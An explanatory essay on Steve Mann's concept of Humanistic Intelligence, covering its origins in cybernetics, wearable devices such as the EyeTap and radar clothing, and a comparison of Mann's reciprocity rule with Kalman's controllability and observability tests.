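# Humanistic Intelligence: Keeping a Person Inside the Feedback Loop of a Machine

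## What is Humanistic Intelligence, and where did the idea come from?

Humanistic Intelligence (HI) is intelligence that arises when a person is in the feedback loop of a computational process, with person and machine closely intertwined. In a feedback loop, someone or something senses the results of an action and uses them to choose the next one. Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who has built and worn his own computers since his school days, named HI in the 1990s. Most of the writing that uses the term comes from Mann and his co-authors.

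A bicycle is a simple example of such a loop. The rider presses the pedals or squeezes the brakes, the bicycle responds, and the rider immediately feels the response and adjusts. Mann, Havens and colleagues, in *Sousveillant Cities and Media*, stress that the exchange runs both ways and that nothing processes or delays what the rider feels. If the handlebars turned the wheel two seconds late, most people would fall. After enough practice, riders stop noticing the bicycle as a separate object and treat it as part of the body.

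Strictly speaking, a bicycle is an analogy for HI rather than an example of it, because it contains no computer. Mann and colleagues turn it into an example by adding sensors, actuators and a computer between them, so that the rider shares a loop with a computational process. Sensors, such as cameras and pulse monitors, take in information, and actuators, such as motors, act on the world. A person's counterparts are the senses and the effectors, such as hands. Mann counts six signal paths in the resulting system, linking the person, the machine and their surroundings.

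Mann and colleagues describe cars with cameras that recognise the driver's small gestures, and cars that pass records of speed and acceleration to the police or to insurers, while the average driver can neither understand the car nor repair it. HI distinguishes between surveillance, which is watching from above by an authority or a machine, and sousveillance, from the French for "under", which is watching from below by the person whom others would otherwise only watch. HI requires sousveillance wherever there is surveillance. In *All Reality*, Mann, Furness and colleagues (2018) call this reciprocity HI's core feature: a machine that can sense a person must also let that person sense it.

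Writers on AI policy use the phrase "in the loop" in a different sense. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human in the loop as a person whose contribution the process needs in order to produce a decision. They define a human on the loop as a person outside a process that runs by itself, who can step in to change or stop it. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If a self-driving car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If the car picks its own route and the driver can override it, the driver is on the loop for routing.

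Neither definition requires the person to feel the machine respond. A clerk who clicks "approve" all day is a gate, and therefore in the loop, even if the clerk can perceive very little of the system. Mann's cyclist is in the loop in a much stronger sense. Baum and Laux use a separate term, hybrid intelligence, for cases in which a person's judgement depends on the machine's representations, so that the person thinks through the system. Their example is a surgeon who uses a digital overlay to see structures beneath tissue and bone. Hybrid intelligence is much closer to HI, although this is an inference from the definitions of the two terms.

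### The ancestors

The ideas behind Humanistic Intelligence are older than its name. Feedback as a general principle comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. Wiener saw the same pattern in a thermostat and a nervous system, which both act, register the result and adjust. If one theory covers both, a person and a machine can be parts of the same feedback loop.

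In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, described a partnership between people and computers. He borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it meant two unlike organisms living in close association. He acknowledged that no example involving a computer existed yet, but he hoped that within a few years brains and machines would be very tightly coupled and the pair would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while machines did the routine work. He also wanted people and computers to make decisions together without depending rigidly on programs written in advance.

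Douglas Engelbart had a similar aim and pursued it through tools. His 1962 report set out a programme for augmenting human intellect. Most people remember him for the mouse, but he called it "just a tiny piece" of that larger project. *Homo Cyberneticus* (Rekimoto, 2019) quotes this remark and places Engelbart among the founders of human augmentation. Mann openly acknowledges the kinship. *Wearable Computing* (Mann, 2001) describes how Engelbart, then a radar engineer, realised from looking at a radar screen that the same tube could display letters and graphics, so that people could work with a computer interactively.

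The word "cyborg" comes from Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline. In *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), they proposed adapting people to space by adding devices that would extend the body's own self-regulation. The devices had to work without conscious attention, because an astronaut who had to keep checking and adjusting things to stay alive would be a slave to the machine. One of the first cyborgs was a 220-gram rat with an osmotic pump under its skin that injected chemicals at a slow, controlled rate.

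Mann and colleagues use "cyborg" to describe a cyclist's relationship to the bicycle, which is a generous reading of the term, since the rat did not operate its pump. Clynes and Kline wanted to automate bodily regulation so that the astronaut would be free to explore. Mann wants the person to keep operating the machine, but effortlessly, and asks that the link between a device's inputs and its behaviour remain clearly and continuously visible to the wearer. In both versions the person hardly thinks about the machine, but only in Mann's can they see how it is responding whenever they like.

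Mann mainly added the idea of wearing the computer on the body, and the question of who owns it. Engelbart pictured a mainframe that many people in a large amphitheatre would use together. Mann moved the tools onto one person, as a computer that is always on, always within reach, and usable while walking down stairs. In *University of Toronto WearComp Linux Project*, Mann adds that the wearer must own, operate and control the apparatus, which he likens to a building for one person, shrunk to fit around them. Along with this, he demanded that the wearer be able to watch whoever is watching them, at least as much for political reasons as for engineering ones.

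### The name, and its dates

*Humanistic Intelligence* (Mann, 1997), a text for Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Austria, makes the politics of HI explicit. It opens with the networks of surveillance cameras that already covered public areas in cities such as Liverpool and Baltimore. Department stores also filmed their customers while forbidding them to film. Mann proposed HI as a basis for self-determination against this surveillance, and offered "smart people" as an alternative to the "smart rooms", "smart floors" and "smart toilets" that designers were promoting at the time.

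In *Humanistic Intelligence*, Mann illustrates what he meant by a smart person with a radar set he built into his clothes. He connected it to vibrating pads on his body, so that he could feel someone approaching from behind as pressure on his back. The pressure was very faint at 20 or 30 metres, stronger at 10 metres, and hard to ignore within stabbing distance. If the person came up on his left, he felt it on his left side. The radar gave him a new sense without making the room around him any smarter. Mann was his own test subject, though, and offers no measurements of how much safer or better informed the radar made him.

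Mann became a professor at Toronto in 1998. A biographical note in the ISEA Archives, the records of an electronic-arts symposium, says he set up a "Humanistic Intelligence" lab there to "invent the camera of the future". In *Beyond Wearable Computing*, Mann (1998) presented wearable cameras to a computing conference as an example of HI. That November, he published the long technical statement of the idea in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, the journal of the main professional body for electrical engineers. Its title begins "Humanistic Computing", but Mann called it "Humanistic intelligence" when he later cited it in Linux Journal, so the label may not have quite settled.

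*Wearable Computing* (2001), Mann's introduction to a special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, defines HI in roughly the form that later papers repeat. The issue included other people's work on a portable help desk (from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM), a system that assists ballroom dancers, and an aid for people with visual impairments. Mann, the guest editor, presented these projects as attempts at HI, which is weak evidence that the contributors saw them that way.

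In 2013 Mann published "The Society of Intelligent Veillance" with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. They restated the definition of HI and predicted that a person joined to a sufficiently advanced wearable computer would become a single "cyborg" of superhuman intelligence. The definition does not depend on this prediction.

Mann dates the idea much earlier than any of these publications. He wrote in 2001 that the HI framework "arose in Canada in the 1970s and early 1980s" and that he had formulated the ideas some 30 years before. Taken literally, that means about 1971, when he would have been a child, since he enrolled at university in 1982 according to *The Accidental Engineer Who Conjured Up Extended Reality* (Jones, 2025).

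The evidence for early equipment is better. Jones tells how Mann, at 12, mounted a broken oscillograph (a device that draws electrical signals as moving traces) on roller-skate wheels, connected it to a police radar and rolled it back and forth until the radar's waveform appeared in space. Mann and colleagues reproduce a photograph of radio waves, made with a row of electric lights, which they date to July 6, 1974. These accounts rest largely on Mann's own testimony, and they don't show that he already had a theory of feedback between people and computers. It seems safest to date the equipment to the 1970s, on Mann's word, and the named theory to the late 1990s, when other people could read it.

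### What HI was meant to replace

Mann first criticized smart rooms. He traces one influential design, the "Reactive Room", to its designer's interest in urinals that flush automatically. One urinal patent places the sensor where an adult of average height will not see it, to discourage tampering. Another patent covers a system that monitors whether employees wash their hands after using the toilet. A third uses a video camera to detect smoke, and its inventors point out that the same camera can also keep watch over the area. Mann objects that someone other than the occupant designs such a space. The designer may well mean to help, but the occupant often cannot check, because he or she cannot learn what the sensors do or where their data go.

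Mann's disagreement with artificial intelligence (AI) was about its purpose. In the Ars Electronica text, he wrote that the goal of HI was to "become" intelligent, through prostheses of a sort, so that intelligent machines would not replace or disenfranchise people. According to the 2001 introduction, HI hardware should assist human intelligence directly, whereas AI aims to emulate or replace it.

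Mann has since softened this position. Mann and colleagues gloss HI as "human-in-the-loop-AI", and *Sousveillant Cities and Media* calls it "machine learning done right". As a rival to AI, HI would lose ground with every advance in autonomous machines, but if it is a condition on how people build AI, any AI system can be checked against it. The later position is more useful now that AI is everywhere, but "human-in-the-loop-AI" is an unfortunate gloss. By Baum and Laux's definition, the clerk clicking "approve" is a human in the loop, yet that clerk may have none of the mutual sensing that HI requires.

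The disagreement with human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, goes deeper. Mann (1997), in *'Eudaemonic Eye'*, described his wearable cameras as the result of "deconstructing" that field. Four years later, he argued that the field's name implies that person and computer are two separate things that happen to interact. He prefers to regard the computer as a second brain and its sensors as additional senses. In his view, the computer also uses the wearer's mind and body as a peripheral, the computing term for an attached device such as a printer. Many readers will find this last idea unappealing, but it is central for Mann because the person and the computer must each serve in the other's feedback loop.

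This difference affects design. An engineer who thinks of the person and the machine as separate will try to make the machine learn about its user. Mann thinks it more important that the user learn the machine, much as a small child takes years to master its own hands, so he wants an interface that stays constant and isn't so clever that it confuses people. He concedes that some of his devices took years of use before they felt natural. This makes the theory hard to test, because when a trial with beginners shows no benefit, a defender can always say they needed more practice.

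### How far the term has travelled

Humanistic Intelligence has not spread very far. Synced's *A Brief Introduction to Humanistic Intelligence* (2017) reported that most of the research and development took place in Mann's own laboratory in Toronto. Jones, who profiled Mann in 2025 to mark an IEEE award, credits him with wearable computing and sousveillance but never mentions Humanistic Intelligence. Mann now often uses other terms. In *Advancing Technology for Humanity and Earth (+Water+Air)*, Mann, Cooper and colleagues (2025) write about "Wearable AI" in the form of smart eyeglasses, and about "eXtended Intelligence", their name for AI combined with technology that extends a person's view of the world.

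The older terms "symbiosis" and "augmentation" have been more widely adopted than Mann's. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) traces human-AI collaboration back to Licklider and describes both traditions as still highly influential. Many researchers, then, work on problems close to Mann's without using his term, so anyone looking for evidence for or against HI has to search under other names.

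## How does the loop between person and machine work?

In 2001, Mann described how HI works in terms of three operating modes and six signal paths. The modes describe how closely a device fits around its user. The paths describe what has to flow between the person, the computer and their surroundings, and Mann links each path to a quality the device should have.

### Three operating modes

Constancy means that the device is always on and ready. Mann separates operational constancy, where the device never shuts down completely (though it may sleep to save power), from interactional constancy, where the person can also use it at any moment. A pocket calculator that nobody turns off is operationally constant, but its owner still has to pull it out to read the display or press a key. Mann treats a wristwatch as a borderline case, because the wearer has to turn a wrist to read it.

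Constancy matters because some events are over before anyone can reach for a device. In *Mediated Reality*, Mann gives the example of a shopper who hands over a $20 bill for a $7 item, gets $3 in change and notices the mistake a minute later. The shopper's glasses record continuously and keep the latest five minutes, so pressing one key saves the whole transaction, which a camera in a bag would have missed.

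In the augmentation mode, the computer helps the person do something else. Mann thinks conventional computing wrongly assumes that using the computer is the main task. A wearer may be walking down stairs or finding the way along a corridor, so the computer should improve the wearer's senses or intellect without being distracting. To do that, it needs cameras, microphones or other sensors that register what is happening around the wearer.

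In mediation, the computer sits between the person and the world and can alter what passes in either direction. Mann calls the inward side solitude. Glasses might block out a billboard, for example, or replace it with a picture of a waterfall. He calls the outward side privacy, meaning control over the information that leaves. A wearer might share more with close family than with strangers. Mann compares this control to the long robes that stick fighters wear to hide their feet from opponents. The wearer decides how closed off to be, and most real devices combine modes. A welding helmet that Mann and colleagues describe dims the electric arc, brightens the shadows around it and adds computer-generated content to the view.

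Mann also argues that a worn computer protects privacy better than a desktop. Encryption on a desktop has a weak point between the person and the machine, where someone can look over the user's shoulder, hide a camera above the keyboard or plant a malicious program. A computer that hardly ever leaves the body gives an intruder fewer chances. This is a good argument about physical access, but it doesn't cover attacks over a network, and Mann's own glasses were connected to the internet by radio.

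Mediation requires the most trust, since the wearer perceives only what the computer passes on. Mann and colleagues point out that any video display in front of the eyes changes the view, even if its designer only meant to add labels. They cite evidence that head-mounted displays can do lasting harm, as well as lasting good when used to treat phobias and post-traumatic stress. They urge extra care with mediating technology.

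### Six signal paths

Two of the six paths connect the person directly to the surroundings, as they would without a computer. Mann wants the incoming path to be unmonopolizing, meaning the device does not cut the wearer off from the world the way a virtual reality game does. He wants the outgoing path to be unrestrictive, so the wearer can do other things while using the device, such as jogging while typing.

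Two more paths connect the computer to the surroundings. The computer should be attentive, sensing the surroundings in several ways at once to make the wearer more aware of them. It should also be communicative, letting the wearer send messages to other people or make expressive media.

The remaining two paths run between the person and the computer. The computer must be observable, meaning that the wearer can perceive its output at any time except during a blink. It must also be controllable, meaning that the wearer can take over at any time, even from an automated process. In Mann's example, someone who has highlighted 50 documents presses Enter by accident, and an application opens them all. A Halt button would let that person "break open the control loop and become part of the loop".

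HI therefore accepts automation, provided that the person can break into it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person at the keyboard starts out on the loop, and pressing Halt brings them into it, because the process then waits for them. They also have to see the documents opening in order to know that it is time to press the button, so the control is worth little without the observability. (Control theory has formal versions of both ideas, which the next section explains.)

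A machine can do much of the work while leaving the person in charge. In *Humanistic Intelligence (HI)*, a 1997 post to an Ars Electronica forum, Mann describes a camcorder that chooses its own exposure settings. The viewfinder immediately shows the effect of each choice, and a well-designed manual override lets the user change it. Mann is happy for the camera to have this "intelligence" because it frees the user to think about composition. He objects only to "theft of control", his term for taking control away from a user who wants more of it.

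His counter-example in the same post is a remotely operated device that inflicts pain on prisoners to make them obey. The prisoner and the device are closely joined, but somebody else controls the device. An earlier version of Mann's definition, reproduced in Cyborg Anthro Wiki's *Mann's Operational Modes of Wearable Computing*, rules out such a device by requiring that other people cannot observe or control the computer unless the wearer lets them.

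### How the diagram changed

In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* (2016), Mann redrew the six paths in terms of body parts and machine parts. The person has senses and effectors, the machine has sensors and actuators, and two links join the person to the machine. The table matches these labels to the 2001 attributes.

| Signal runs from | Signal runs to | 2001 attribute | 2016 label |
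|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Person | Unmonopolizing | Senses |
| Person | Surroundings | Unrestrictive | Effectors |
| Surroundings | Machine | Attentive | Sensors |
| Machine | Surroundings | Communicative | Actuators |
| Machine | Person | Observable | Observability (sousveillance) |
| Person | Machine | Controllable | Controllability (surveillance) |

In the last row, the meaning of "controllable" changes between 2001 and 2016. In 2001, it meant that the wearer could take over at any time, but in 2016 Mann explains controllability as "being watched". The two are related, because a machine has to sense a person, even if only through a button press, before it can respond to them. But a machine can also sense people who can't control it, as a shop's security camera does with customers. Anyone who checked a system against the 2016 diagram alone might approve a machine that monitors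 its user closely but has no Halt button, so the 2001 wording is still necessary.

The diagram in Mann and colleagues' 2018 paper has the same parts but a different rule. In 2016 Mann asked for surveillance and sousveillance "in proper balance", but this is hard to check because he doesn't say how to measure the balance. An engineer can check the 2018 rule, the reciprocity requirement, sensor by sensor. Mann and colleagues also say that all six paths would ideally be free of digital artefacts, such as visible steps between levels of brightness.

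Mann built a light switch that people hate using, to show what happens when feedback from the machine to the person fails. Its single button toggles the light, but he added a random delay of three to five seconds and made the switch lose about one press in ten. People press it, see nothing happen and press again, which usually cancels the first press. If the losses are independent, two presses leave the light off 82% of the time, because both get through and cancel out in 81% of cases and neither gets through in 1%. The user can't tell a slow press from a lost one, so they don't know whether to press again.

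### Feeling someone approach

Mann's radar clothing, which presses on his back more strongly as someone gets nearer, shows how signals travel around the loop. The radar sends out radio waves, which bounce off whatever is behind him. If that object is moving towards or away from him, the returning waves have a slightly different frequency, which is known as the Doppler effect. His circuits process this difference and use it to drive the vibrating pads. When he feels the pressure, he can turn round or step aside, which changes his position relative to the other person and therefore what he feels next.

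In this loop, signals go from the surroundings to the machine's sensors, from the machine to Mann's skin, and from Mann back to the surroundings through his movements. His eyes and ears stay free, so the device doesn't monopolize his attention or restrict him.

Deciding what to leave out is the harder problem. When a person walks forward, most things behind them, such as the ground and parked cars, are moving away relative to them. Mann designed a radar that could distinguish approach from retreat, and he added up the approaching part of the signal to get what he calls a saliency index, a measure of how much attention something deserves. The index controls how bright the picture from a rear-facing camera appears in his glasses. In his *Artist Statement*, Mann says that making the wearer blind to objects moving away solves the problem of "information overload". He began the system as art and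 hoped that it might one day help people with impaired vision.

This filtering makes the clothing bearable, but it also means that the machine determines what the wearer will not notice. A radar that relies on the Doppler effect barely registers a person standing still behind a wearer who is also standing still. The wearer feels no pressure and can easily assume that nobody is there.

In *Cyborg Seeks Community* (MIT Technology Review, 1999), Mann recalls an earlier "vibravest" he invented while at McMaster University. Wearing it, he could walk down a hallway with his eyes closed, confident that he would feel any wall as a vibration on that side. He also found he could think more clearly without the visual information. This, too, is one inventor's account of his own experience. *Vironment* (Mann, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) describes a related device for social distancing, which combines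 sonar with computer vision and a display worn over the eye.

### The EyeTap

The EyeTap, Mann's main example of mediation, in effect makes the eye work as both a camera and a display. Mann explains the principle by imagining an opaque pane of glass that absorbs incoming light and turns it into numbers, and a second pane that turns numbers back into rays of light. If the two panes are back to back and each outgoing ray continues along the line of the incoming one, the wearer seems to be looking through clear glass. A computer between the panes can then change what the wearer sees by changing the numbers.

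In the working device, an optical part called a diverter redirects light headed for the eye into a camera. The computer processes the image, and an "aremac" ("camera" spelled backwards) produces new light for the eye. Mann compares this to a hearing aid, which processes sound between its microphone and its speaker.

The light the device produces has to match the light it replaces in direction and apparent distance, or the world will look wrong. Mann describes three ways of getting the distance right. In the simplest, the camera focuses automatically and the aremac copies its setting, so a distant object also looks distant. In the second, the device estimates the distance at which the eye is focusing and sets both the camera and the aremac to match. The third is a two-eyed version, in which the left camera sets the focus for the right camera and both aremacs, as well as the angle between the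 two lines of sight. The second method has an especially tight loop, because the wearer controls it just by looking at something and sees the result in the same place.

Timing matters as much as alignment. Mann's glasses took 60 pictures a second, more than the radio link could send. When the link lost a picture, Mann had the system send the newest one instead of resending the lost one, since an old picture is of little use to someone steering by it. Small errors in the camera's position matter too. In *Adjusting to Google Glass May Be Hard*, fluxgate quotes Mann's recollection that the camera on his first wearable system sat close to one eye but did not quite share its viewpoint. Mann cited this experience when he warned that Google Glass could cause disorientation and eyestrain.

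The EyeTap conflicts somewhat with Mann's own requirement that a device be unmonopolizing, meaning that it doesn't cut the wearer off from the world. He describes his filtering sunglasses as completely opaque except for what the computer copies across, so if the computer fails, the wearer loses that view of the world. He also says in Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Mann* (2019) that he has been interested in seeing "truth, rather than fiction", which is hard to reconcile with replacing a billboard with a waterfall. His best answer is probably that the wearer chose the waterfall and can turn it off.

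### The distress index

Mann's personal safety system senses the wearer's body as well as the surroundings. It measures heart rate electrically and footsteps with sensors in the shoes. Mann imagines a robber with a shotgun demanding cash. The victim's heart speeds up while their footsteps slow down, which is unusual because people's hearts normally beat faster when they move more. Mann suggests roughly estimating distress by dividing heart rate by footstep rate over some period of time, which gives the number of heartbeats per step.

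The figures in the next table are invented for illustration, and so is the rule that the alarm goes off above 4 heartbeats per step. Each row covers one minute.

| Situation | Heartbeats | Steps | Heartbeats per step | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 100 | 120 | 0.8 | No |
| Robber makes the wearer stop | 140 | 20 | 7 | Yes |
| Wearer sits down after running for a bus | 130 | 10 | 13 | Yes |
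| Wearer reads at home | 65 | 5 | 13 | Yes |
| Wearer runs away from a robber | 170 | 170 | 1 | No |

The alarm correctly goes off during the robbery, but it also goes off for the bus passenger and for someone reading at home. The index gets large whenever the wearer takes few steps, even if the wearer is calm, and if the wearer takes no steps, the calculation divides by zero. A person fleeing from a robber scores about the same as someone out for a walk. Also requiring a heart rate well above its resting level would prevent the false alarm at home but not the one on the bus.

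Researchers still struggle with the bus passenger's problem. Ven, Gevonden and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerometer‐based heart rate adjustment for ambulatory stress research*, explain that the body's physical demands make it hard to detect mental stress from heart rate in everyday life, and that correcting for them can help. BBC Science Focus' *These two simple numbers can predict your heart disease risk* reports a medical use for a quotient like Mann's. In a study of more than 7,000 Fitbit users, heart rate per step appeared to be a potentially stronger risk factor for cardiovascular disease than step count. This measure of health changes slowly and doesn't help distinguish a robbery from a bus ride.

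Mann called the quotient rough and said he was developing more advanced methods. When the system detects distress, or the wearer triggers the alarm by hand, it sends live video to friends and relatives the wearer has chosen in advance. Mann preferred them to the police because he expected many false alarms, and a friend watching the video can see, for example, that the wearer is only sitting on a bus. His general rules from 2001 presumably imply that the wearer should also be able to watch the index rise and cancel the call.

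### Learning the machine

Mann accepts that a device may take years to learn if it becomes easy to use afterward. In the Ars Electronica post, he explains that the interface has to stay constant during those years. The interface between brain and hand never changes, so people eventually use their hands with almost no mental effort. The hand also responds without noticeable delay, so it never seems to act on its own. He thinks a machine needs both consistency and speed to become an extension of its user.

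An adaptive device instead changes its own behaviour to suit its user. For example, a keyboard could keep moving the letters its owner typed most often into the easiest positions. This might help someone who searches for every key, but a touch-typist would be lost after each rearrangement because their fingers had learned the old layout. The radar clothing would have the same problem if its software adjusted the pads according to how nervous the wearer seemed. A given pressure would no longer correspond to a given distance, so the wearer could not learn what it meant.

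Mann's approach therefore suits people who will use one device for years, while adaptive devices suit people who need help immediately. Adapting to a device can also make it harder to stop using it. In 1997 Mann wrote that, after wearing his apparatus for many years, he relied on it to see properly and would be in danger of tripping or falling without it. He used this partly to argue against shopkeepers who told him to remove it. This dependence is also a drawback of the adaptation he recommends, because a person who has adapted to a machine may not cope well when it breaks.

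These claims are based on plenty of experience, but nearly all of it is Steve Mann's. The University of Toronto's *Meet Steve Mann, father of wearable computing* credits him with 35 years of field testing. In 2001 Mann wrote that he might be the only person living continuously in a computer-mediated reality, apart from at most a dozen or so of his students. His experience is good evidence that a determined person can adapt to such a life. It is much weaker evidence of how long other people would take to adapt, or how many would give up, especially since he designed the equipment himself and wanted it to work.

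### Loops that run through the heart and brain

In 2002 Mann and his co-authors described HI systems in which the wearer does not have to press anything. *On the design of HI-based biofeedback interfaces* (Chen, Sadeghi and Mann, 2002) presents the HI-Cam, a wearable camera that responds to an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The computer breaks the EEG signal into its component frequencies, measures the strength of each and uses the results to control features of an EyeTap. The wearer sees the changed picture, which completes the loop. Another paper on the same camera, *HI-Cam*, argues that EyeTaps are particularly well suited to control by brainwaves.

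Fung and Mann (2002), in *Exploring humanistic intelligence through physiologically mediated reality*, wanted to make a lifelong heart monitor fun to wear, so they connected it to a device that alters what the wearer sees and hears according to the heart's electrical signal. They also added music, which changes the picture and heightens the wearer's emotional response. The stronger emotion affects the heartbeat, which changes the sights and sounds again. In their abstract, they call the experience interesting but give no measurements of how much anyone's heartbeat changed.

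An independent experiment supports one link in this loop. *Self-representation in mediated environments* (2008) presented heartbeat sounds and vibrations to 24 people and found that the sounds changed their own heartbeats. This makes it plausible that Fung and Mann's wearers were affecting themselves through the machine. However, the experiment did not test HI, and the researchers chose the heartbeats, so the participants' own hearts did not drive the sound.

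Mann is still interested in the body's signals. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed AI eyeglasses that would relate irregularities in the wearer's heartbeat to what the outward-facing cameras were recording at the time.

Biofeedback systems can also be controllable in one sense but not the other. The machine senses the wearer in great detail, as the 2016 diagram requires, but people can't slow their hearts at will the way they can lift a foot off a pedal. If exciting music speeds up the heart, and the faster heartbeat makes the sights and sounds more exciting still, the wearer may be unable to tone them down by calming down first. To meet the 2001 rule, such a system needs a separate control that works regardless of heart rate, such as an off switch.

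## Why does control require sensing in both directions?

An off switch is only useful to someone who can tell when to press it. The reciprocity rule that Mann and colleagues set out in 2018 addresses this by requiring a fully closed loop, in which a person can sense any machine that senses them. Mann had given an engineering argument for the rule two years earlier. He wrote that HI is based on control theory, so its feedback loop is incomplete without both controllability, which he explains as "being watched", and observability, which he explains as "watching".

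Suppose a machine registers every button a person presses but gives no sign of what it does in response. The person can keep pressing buttons, but can't base the next press on the result of the last one. Signals flow only one way, so there is no feedback loop and, by Mann's definition, no humanistic intelligence. This argument is separate from his political one, which is about the power of whoever owns the sensors.

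The 2018 rule is weaker than the 2016 argument in that it doesn't exclude a printed book. The rule covers only machines that sense their users, and a book doesn't sense its reader. But a book and its reader don't form a feedback loop, because nothing the reader does changes the text. The 2016 argument excludes the book by requiring sensing in both directions.

Neither version specifies how much of a machine a person must be able to sense. Mann and colleagues describe a lamp that reveals a surveillance camera's field of view. A sensitive amplifier picks up weak radio signals and drives a powerful bulb. When the bulb's light reaches the camera, the signal changes slightly, the amplifier locks on to the change, and the bulb glows brightly. Someone can therefore trace the field of view by waving the bulb around a dark room. They still can't tell whether anyone is recording them, or whether software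 is comparing their face with a database. Control theory offers a more exact way to describe what a person can and can't find out.

### Kalman's two tests

*Controllability and Observability*, a set of Rutgers University lecture notes, credits the engineer Rudolf Kalman with introducing both concepts in 1960. Roughly, a system is controllable if you can make it do whatever you want, and observable if you can see its inner workings.

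In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman uses "plant" for the object that someone wants to control, such as a car. Its inputs are what the controller can change, such as the accelerator and steering wheel. Its outputs are what the controller can measure directly, such as the speed on the speedometer. Its state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with the later inputs, is enough to predict what the plant will do.

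A plant is completely controllable if, from every possible state, some sequence of inputs brings it to rest at zero in a finite time. It is completely observable if someone who knows the rules by which it changes, but not its starting state, can work out its whole state by measuring its outputs for a finite time.

For linear systems with fixed rules, Kalman reduced both questions to arithmetic. *Categories in control* (2016) gives the tests in modern notation. A matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how the inputs affect it, and C describes which parts of it reach the outputs. If the state contains n numbers, the tests are:

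- The system is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.
- The system is observable if the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows (or columns) that are independent of one another, so a row that repeats another doesn't increase the rank.

A cart on a straight track has a state made up of its position in metres and its velocity in metres per second. Each second, the position changes by the velocity, and the velocity stays the same unless the operator pushes the cart. Written row by row, the state matrix is A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The table compares two displays that each show the operator only one number.

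| Display | C | CA | Rank | What the operator can work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | [1, 0] | [1, 1] | 2 | Position and velocity |
| Velocity only | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 | Velocity |

If the position display reads 10 and then 12, the operator knows that the cart is moving at 2 metres per second. If the velocity display reads 2 and then 2 again, the cart could be anywhere on the track, and further readings won't help. (Someone who already knew where the cart started could keep a running total, but Kalman's test is for people who don't.)

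If a push changes the velocity directly, B is a column containing 0 and 1. The controllability matrix then has rank 2 with either display, so two pushes are always enough to bring the cart to rest at zero. The first push must change the velocity by −(starting position + 2 × starting velocity), and the second by (starting position + starting velocity). A cart that starts at 10 metres with a velocity of 2 needs pushes of −14 and +12. A cart that starts at 50 metres with the same velocity needs −54 and +52.

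An operator with only the velocity display sees a 2 in both cases and can't tell which pushes to use, even though the right pushes exist. This is the best mathematical reason to say that control requires sensing. Kalman also proved that, for a completely controllable plant, the only rule that brings every state to zero in the fewest steps is one that calculates each input from the current state. He pointed out that he had not assumed feedback at the outset. It followed from the requirement to reach zero in the fewest steps.

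### How formal is Mann's argument?

Mann's conclusion is sound for HI, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "controllable". In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) states that controllability is independent of how a system's outputs are formed, so a machine with a blank screen can still be controllable in this sense. He shows that any linear system divides into four parts: controllable and observable, controllable only, observable only, and neither.

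The missing premise is that the person chooses each action by looking at the results of earlier ones. HI includes this premise by definition, since it puts the person in a feedback loop. The mathematics then supports a narrower rule than Mann's: a controller must be able to sense what it controls. A machine that controls a person needs to sense the person, but the person doesn't need to understand the machine.

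Kalman's principle of duality closely links controllability and observability, but it doesn't help Mann because it relates two different plants. A plant is completely controllable exactly when its dual is completely observable, and the dual is made by swapping inputs with outputs, transposing the matrix and reversing time. Engineers can use duality to turn a theorem about control into a theorem about observation, but they can't use it to infer that a controllable machine is observable.

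Mann's use of "controllability" for "being watched" is the loosest part of the analogy, because even a machine that responds to everything a person does may not be controllable. Kalman gives the example of two identical processes that receive the same input. Two identical rooms whose heaters share one dial behave in the same way. Turning the dial makes both rooms warmer or cooler, but if one room starts out warmer, the dial can't change how quickly the difference between them fades. The heating system responds to every turn, yet the person can't set the two temperatures independently.

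The labels also depend on whether the plant is the person or the machine. A signal from a person to a machine is the person's output and the machine's input. If the person is the plant, being watched by a machine could therefore equally count as the person's observability. Mann's labels can name the two directions of a loop, but they can't replace the rank tests.

His use of "observability" is much closer to Kalman's. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) treat a display as the output of a system and its user as a special kind of observer. In one example, a robot moves along a line and carries a camera that turns independently. The system's state consists of the robot's position, velocity and acceleration, and the camera's heading. They calculate how many of these four a user could recover from each display.

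| Display | Parts of the state the user can recover |
|---|---|
| Position | 3 |
| Velocity | 2 |
| Acceleration | 1 |
| Camera heading | 1 |
| Position and camera heading | 4 |

Vinod and colleagues look for the smallest display that is sufficient for the task, rather than insisting on all four, because too much information can overwhelm the user. If the task is to keep the robot above a minimum speed, a velocity display is enough, even though it doesn't reveal the position. They have also applied the method to a standard model of a power grid with 118 connection points, where showing everything would be a poor solution. The reciprocity rule could reasonably be made precise in the same way, by requiring that a person be able to recover the parts of the machine's state that matter for the task. The HI papers don't state the rule in this form.

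Vinod and colleagues' 2020 method shows more to users who trust the automation less and allows a smaller display for those who trust it more. This partly conflicts with Mann and colleagues' argument in *Sousveillant Cities and Media* that machines deserve more trust when they reveal their internal state. Under the 2020 method, a user who trusts a faulty machine too much could get the display on which the fault is hardest to see. Mann's position is safer in this case, although it doesn't address overload.

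Hidden states also limit how much a person can learn about a machine by practice, which is Mann's preferred method. Kalman proved in 1963 that experiments with a linear system's inputs and outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blames inaccurate stability analyses on engineers who overlooked the rest of the system. If the cart had a motor that was slowly overheating, and its temperature affected neither the motion nor the display, an operator could practise for years without finding out until the motor caught fire.

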